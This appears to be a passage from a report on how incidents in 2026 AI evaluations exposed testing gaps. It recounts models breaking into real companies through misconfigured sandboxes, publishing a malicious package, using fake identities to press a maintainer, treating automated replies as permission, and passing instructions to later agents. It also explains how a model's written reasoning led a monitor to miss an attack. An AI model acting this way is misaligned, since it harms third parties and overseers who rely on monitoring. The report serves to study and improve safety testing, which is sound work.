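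These dangers are a good reason to use scripted programs and isolated networks, but they don't justify testing only the expected threat. The European stress tests examined floods far beyond the plants' designs without putting any reactor at risk. An organization can likewise do much of the search for a breaking point on paper, using times from small drills. Staff at Tarn Cottages could time one person changing ten door codes, calculate how long 400 would take, and run a larger drill only to check the parts of the estimate they trust least. They would also need to repeat the small drill. If ten codes took 15 minutes in March but take 40 in August, when half the staff are new, the margin they calculated in spring no longer applies.

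## How incidents reveal what the tests missed

Suppose that, despite its tests and drills, Tarn Cottages loses a door code in August and a stranger spends the night in one of its houses. Staff will want to know why the tests missed the problem. The gap can be in any of five places.

| Where the gap lies | Example at Tarn Cottages |
|---|---|
| Nobody imagined the threat | Staff never considered that copies of the assistant might spread one another's mistakes |
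| Someone imagined it, but nobody tested it | A manager worried about patient impostors, but every test ended after one message |
| The test was too small | The assistant leaks a code in 1 conversation out of 10,000, and staff ran 520 trials |
| The failure was in the test records, but nobody noticed | One reply told a stranger where the key safe was, but the scoring program looked only for door codes |
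| Someone noticed, but nobody acted | A tester reported that reply in June, and nobody had fixed the fault by August |

One incident can involve several of these gaps. The Hugging Face breach was mainly a failure to act on a warning. In June, OpenAI's staff had seen agents passing messages and moving through the network, but they let the test continue.

Almost any threat looks obvious once it has happened, so it is hard to judge whether anyone could have imagined it beforehand. The best evidence is the organisation's records from before the incident, such as a list of risks, an alert or a test transcript.

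### Six runs out of 141,006

On 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test, Anthropic began searching its records for similar behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of them, Claude broke into the real systems of outside organisations. In four of the six, Claude attacked the same company, so Anthropic counted three incidents.

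All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model must break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. According to its instructions, Claude had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the four related runs, the fictional target shared its name with a real company, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked the real one. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software registry, and 15 real systems ran it. An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then concluded that the target was real and stopped.

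Six runs out of 141,006 is about 1 in 23,500. If each run independently had that chance, a test of 2,100 runs would produce no cases about 91% of the time. Testers would need about 70,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

However, the rate can't be applied to other tests. BTW Media describes the 141,006 runs as the scope of a review and notes that they differed in model, benchmark, configuration and date. The failures were also clustered. Suppose testers ran the exercise with the real company's name 20 times, and Claude attacked the company in four of those runs. The rate for that exercise would be 20%, and 2,100 more runs of unrelated exercises on a sealed network would provide no information about it.

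The rate also depends on which transcripts are counted. In September, Anthropic reported that its first search had missed some transcripts of runs with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, from January, which brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many unrelated to hacking, and found no other case as severe. Seven in 481 million is about 1 in 69 million. Neither this rate nor 1 in 23,500 measures how likely Claude is to attack a real system when it has a hacking task and an open connection.

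The evidence of these attacks was in Anthropic's records, but nobody had noticed it. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April and went undiscovered until July, while the January attack went undiscovered until August. Anthropic says its suite had never included an exercise that both gave mixed signals about whether the setting was real and had no solution within the exercise's limits. But it had described milder forms of the same recklessness and biased reasoning in earlier system cards.

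Short tests would probably have missed some of these attacks. The runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours. In the run Anthropic studied most closely, Opus 4.7 took about 1,800 actions against its permitted target before it found the real company. If testers had stopped that run after 1,000 actions, they would have recorded no attack on an outsider.

Long runs had already been a problem with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic reviewed for 24 hours before wider internal use. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* notes that such runs were hard to test in a short period, and that the most concerning behaviour emerged only later, in monitored internal use.

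### One fault, several customers

All four of Anthropic's incidents happened in exercises built by Irregular, the security testing company that later assessed GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic notified Irregular on 27 July. OpenAI (2026) says Irregular told it two days later that an OpenAI model had also exploited a real website whose address matched a fictional target's name. ComplexDiscovery reports that Meta disclosed another case, which an Irregular spokesperson attributed to the same fault as Anthropic's incidents.

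Irregular presented the fault as simple. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) quotes its statement that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action" and that there were no "current open issues". According to a column in SC Media, Irregular later traced its customers' public disclosures to one underlying issue in a single evaluation scenario. Anthropic, however, describes a different fictional scenario for each of its first three incidents, so Irregular may have meant the shared test environment.

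If the incidents the three companies disclosed had the same cause, they are evidence of only one configuration fault. They still show that models from three developers would attack real systems when the connection was open.

Irregular's account, as the column reports it, can be criticized for not saying how many runs or customers used the faulty setup. Without the number of runs, outsiders can't tell whether models attacked real systems in most of the runs where they could or in only a few. ITPro's *AI testing firm Irregular the source of ‘misconfigurations’* notes that Irregular also lists Google as a customer. A total, broken down by customer, would show whether anyone else's tests had used the same setup.

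### The UK institute's incident

On 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving one of its test systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had been comparing two cyber ranges in 122 runs using seven models. In 10 runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions aimed at real people and organisations. Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and used fake identities to press a maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI stopped the runs within about an hour of the alert, but the behaviour had begun three days earlier.

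Both of Sol's actions came from a single run, so Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or 21%. At that rate, ten independent runs would have about a 90% chance of showing the behaviour at least once. Across all models, the rate was 10 in 122, nearly 2,000 times the rate in Anthropic's first review.

The circumstances probably explain much of the difference. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access, and in some runs faulty instructions led the agents to believe they couldn't solve the task within its limits. The runs also weren't independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public for later agents to use.

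Replays of the attack also suggest that it was rare because the situation that led to it was rare. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that when Anthropic restarted models from one point in the transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* reports that in AISI's own experiments, Mythos 5 kept attacking at the same rate after researchers told it that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. Testers could therefore learn more about this failure by recreating the situation than by running thousands of ordinary trials.

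AISI had judged the risk of open internet access acceptable for earlier models. It had not yet tightened that access for stronger models, and it admits that it didn't revisit its judgement quickly enough. Staff also knew that agents broke rules, because on 21 July, four days before the first unsanctioned action, AISI had reported cheating in all of its cyber evaluations.

Simon Willison, a software developer, called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given the open internet access and disabled safeguards. He wrote this after the attacks, so AISI's admission is better evidence that the danger was foreseeable. It is more plausible that no one had imagined the attempts to manipulate real people, since AISI had never observed such behaviour before.

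### A simulated version of the attack

In September, AISI published a test of whether other models would attempt a similar supply-chain attack, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* explains that the model started with a summary of earlier failed attempts at a hacking exercise. AISI disabled the safeguards against hacking but ran the test in a simulation, so the agents could not reach real systems.

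GPT-6 Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply telling it to use its best judgement. It sometimes treated this as approval, even when it wrote in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. When AISI rewrote the instructions to limit the task to listed local systems, Astra still occasionally completed an attack on a simulated outside target.

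OpenAI's system card for Astra gives a different figure from AISI, 60 of 499 runs, or 12%. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes a similar design, in which other models simulate the results of every tool.

The 12% and 29.2% figures almost certainly come from different sets of runs. AISI calls the September test "our new evaluation", and its 29.2% counts completed attacks. The 12% appears to count every run in which Astra pursued such an attack, whether or not it finished. Astra couldn't have completed more attacks than it attempted in the same set of runs. Neither Help Net Security nor Gooding explains why the later rate was higher, so it doesn't show that the 12% was wrong or that Astra had become more dangerous.

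Both rates depend heavily on the instructions. When AISI prohibited internet access in the system-card test, instead of leaving the question open, the behaviour appeared in only 2 of 500 runs. The main weakness of both tests is that Astra may have behaved differently because it suspected a simulation.

### OpenAI's test after its own breach

OpenAI also built an evaluation based on its breach. That evaluation produced its preliminary finding that production software and instructions can reduce attacks on outside systems by a factor of more than 100.

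That ratio means little without the two rates behind it. A hundredfold reduction could be a fall from 50% to 0.5% or from 1% to 0.01%. Among 10,000 agents acting separately, a rate of 0.5% would mean about 50 attacks, and a rate of 0.01% about one.

AISI's system-card result gives the claim some independent support. Banning internet access cut the rate about thirtyfold by itself, so stronger instructions and production software together could plausibly cut it a hundredfold. However, the result does not confirm OpenAI's figure, because AISI tested a different model on different tasks.

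To check the claim directly, an outsider would need the tasks, the scoring rule, the number of runs and access to the same models with and without the production settings. Ordinary customers can't remove OpenAI's built-in safeguards, but AISI can disable some of them as a trusted testing partner. It could compare the two rates if OpenAI gave it the evaluation and the models.

Independent repetition matters because two tests prompted by that summer's incidents ranked the same models in opposite orders. In OpenAI's test, Sol often went beyond its authorised target and Astra never did. In AISI's simulation, Astra attacked more than four times as often as Sol. A customer who saw only one result would judge the models' relative safety very differently depending on which one it was. Both results can be correct, because the tests measure different behaviour in different situations.

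Outsiders can check more about an incident when they have the original records. Anthropic has published the transcript of the malicious package attack and agreed to give METR access to its staff and to transcripts outside the incident dates. The initial agreement lasts eight weeks and can be extended. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face breach, by contrast, had to keep to the dates OpenAI set.

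### Testing for yesterday's failure

An incident gives testers a threat they know is possible, but they risk adding only a copy of it to the suite. Anthropic has since made three kinds of incident-based test standard before release: a hacking task with no permitted solution, ordinary coding work that can't be finished without crossing a sandbox boundary, and a simplified copy of the Hugging Face attack. The table gives the share of runs in which each model took severely harmful action, tried to leave the sandbox or attacked the simulated Hugging Face.

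| Model | Hacking task | Coding work | Hugging Face copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% | 0% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% | 0% |

Mythos 5 would have passed a suite that contained only the Hugging Face copy, even though it was responsible for what Anthropic considers the most worrying of its four incidents. The copy did detect a different bad model, a version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic had trained to exploit flaws in scoring, which carried out the attack in 38% of runs.

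There is reason to treat the exact percentages with caution. An automated tester was actively trying to draw out bad behaviour, and in the hacking task the models took severely harmful action only after correctly identifying at least part of the setting as fake.

A test that copies an incident also preserves any mistake in the first explanation of it. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude appeared to believe its targets were simulated. By September, Anthropic had concluded that the reasoning was biased and that it should not have relied so heavily on Claude's account.

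In further experiments, Opus 4.7's behavior depended much more on whether it was told access was forbidden than on whether the company seemed real. When replayed from one point in the transcript, the model acted against the real company about 69% of the time. Adding evidence that the company was genuine left this at about 67%, but a notice that access was forbidden reduced it to about 23%, and a firm note from the operator reduced it to zero. A test designed around the July explanation would have varied realism but not permission.

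Anthropic was also too optimistic at first about the research model that stopped when it recognised a real target. When researchers replayed the transcript from that moment, the model backed away only about 5.5% of the time. Testers need to replay an incident's transcript to know whether its outcome was typical.

New faults can also appear after a known one is fixed. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that by December, AISI was running its hardest cyber range with the internet turned off. A different setup error then gave the models more access to the simulated company's internal systems than AISI had intended. Nobody was harmed, but the models started from an easier position, so their scores don't measure what AISI had planned.

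Incidents are more useful when they change the threat model as well as the list of tests. In its plans for Astra, OpenAI says it needs safeguards against both misuse by attackers and unauthorised action by the model itself. That should lead testers to look for unauthorised action in many kinds of work, including settings nothing like the July breach.

### Choosing between remedies

Searching old records is the easiest way to start. Anthropic identified its first three incidents the day after it began looking, and AISI had scanned about 40,000 historical transcripts by the time iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* was published. But a search finds only the patterns that someone thinks to look for, and it can miss some of those. Anthropic's wider search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful positive control, though that result is consistent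 with a true detection rate as low as 47%.

A model's written reasoning can mislead a search of its transcripts. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of the actions in the malicious package attack, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to treat the setting as simulated. The share rose to about 50% when researchers showed the monitor only the instructions, actions and results. It makes sense to search transcripts both with and without the reasoning, because the same monitor caught the research model's attack only because that model described the harm in writing.

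Evaluators can't search past runs if the records are gone. The SC Media column recommends that they keep a dated record of each run, including the version of the test environment, its actual network access, the targets, the model and the safeguards. Customers should also have the right to ask which of their past runs used a setup that later proved faulty. Such records would have let Irregular count the affected runs. The records need careful protection because a transcript of a real break-in may contain stolen passwords or personal data. Anthropic withheld most of its incident transcripts to protect the organisations that Claude had attacked.

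When organisations share incidents and near misses, others know to search for their own. OpenAI's disclosure led to Anthropic's review, and Irregular notified OpenAI of a further case two days after hearing from Anthropic. Earlier sharing might have prevented some of the attacks. The January run reached the internet by the same route as the research model's later attack, so Irregular could have closed that route months sooner if anyone had noticed and reported it.

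Public summaries help less if they leave out the technical cause. The description in the OECD's *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, mentions a misconfigured test environment but doesn't identify the setting that another tester should check. Companies also have a reason to stay silent about near misses, because reporting one brings bad publicity for harm that never happened. Confidential reports to other testers would reduce the bad publicity, but outsiders could verify less.

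Of these remedies, only reserving effort for new kinds of failure is aimed directly at threats nobody has encountered, and it is the hardest to evaluate. AISI calls spotting novel failures "an urgent and open technical question". A developer could set aside 200 of every 1,000 testing hours for testers working without a checklist, but if they found nothing, the developer wouldn't know whether there was nothing to find. Counting how many kinds of failure have turned up only once would help show whether the search was still productive.

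Part of the reserved time could go to varying the conditions of known incidents. Anthropic did this by giving models an impossible coding task instead of an impossible hacking task. Sonnet 4.6 was the model most likely to try to leave its sandbox in the coding test, a ranking the hacking task had not indicated.

These remedies don't help if people ignore warnings. Anthropic now uses monitors that halt a run when a model probes its sandbox or unexpectedly reaches the internet, and AISI is introducing monitors that can flag or block actions during a test. False alarms will interrupt some harmless runs, but restarting a test is usually easy. If a rule had required any alert to stop the test until a named person recorded why it was safe to continue, OpenAI's agents would have had to stop on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.
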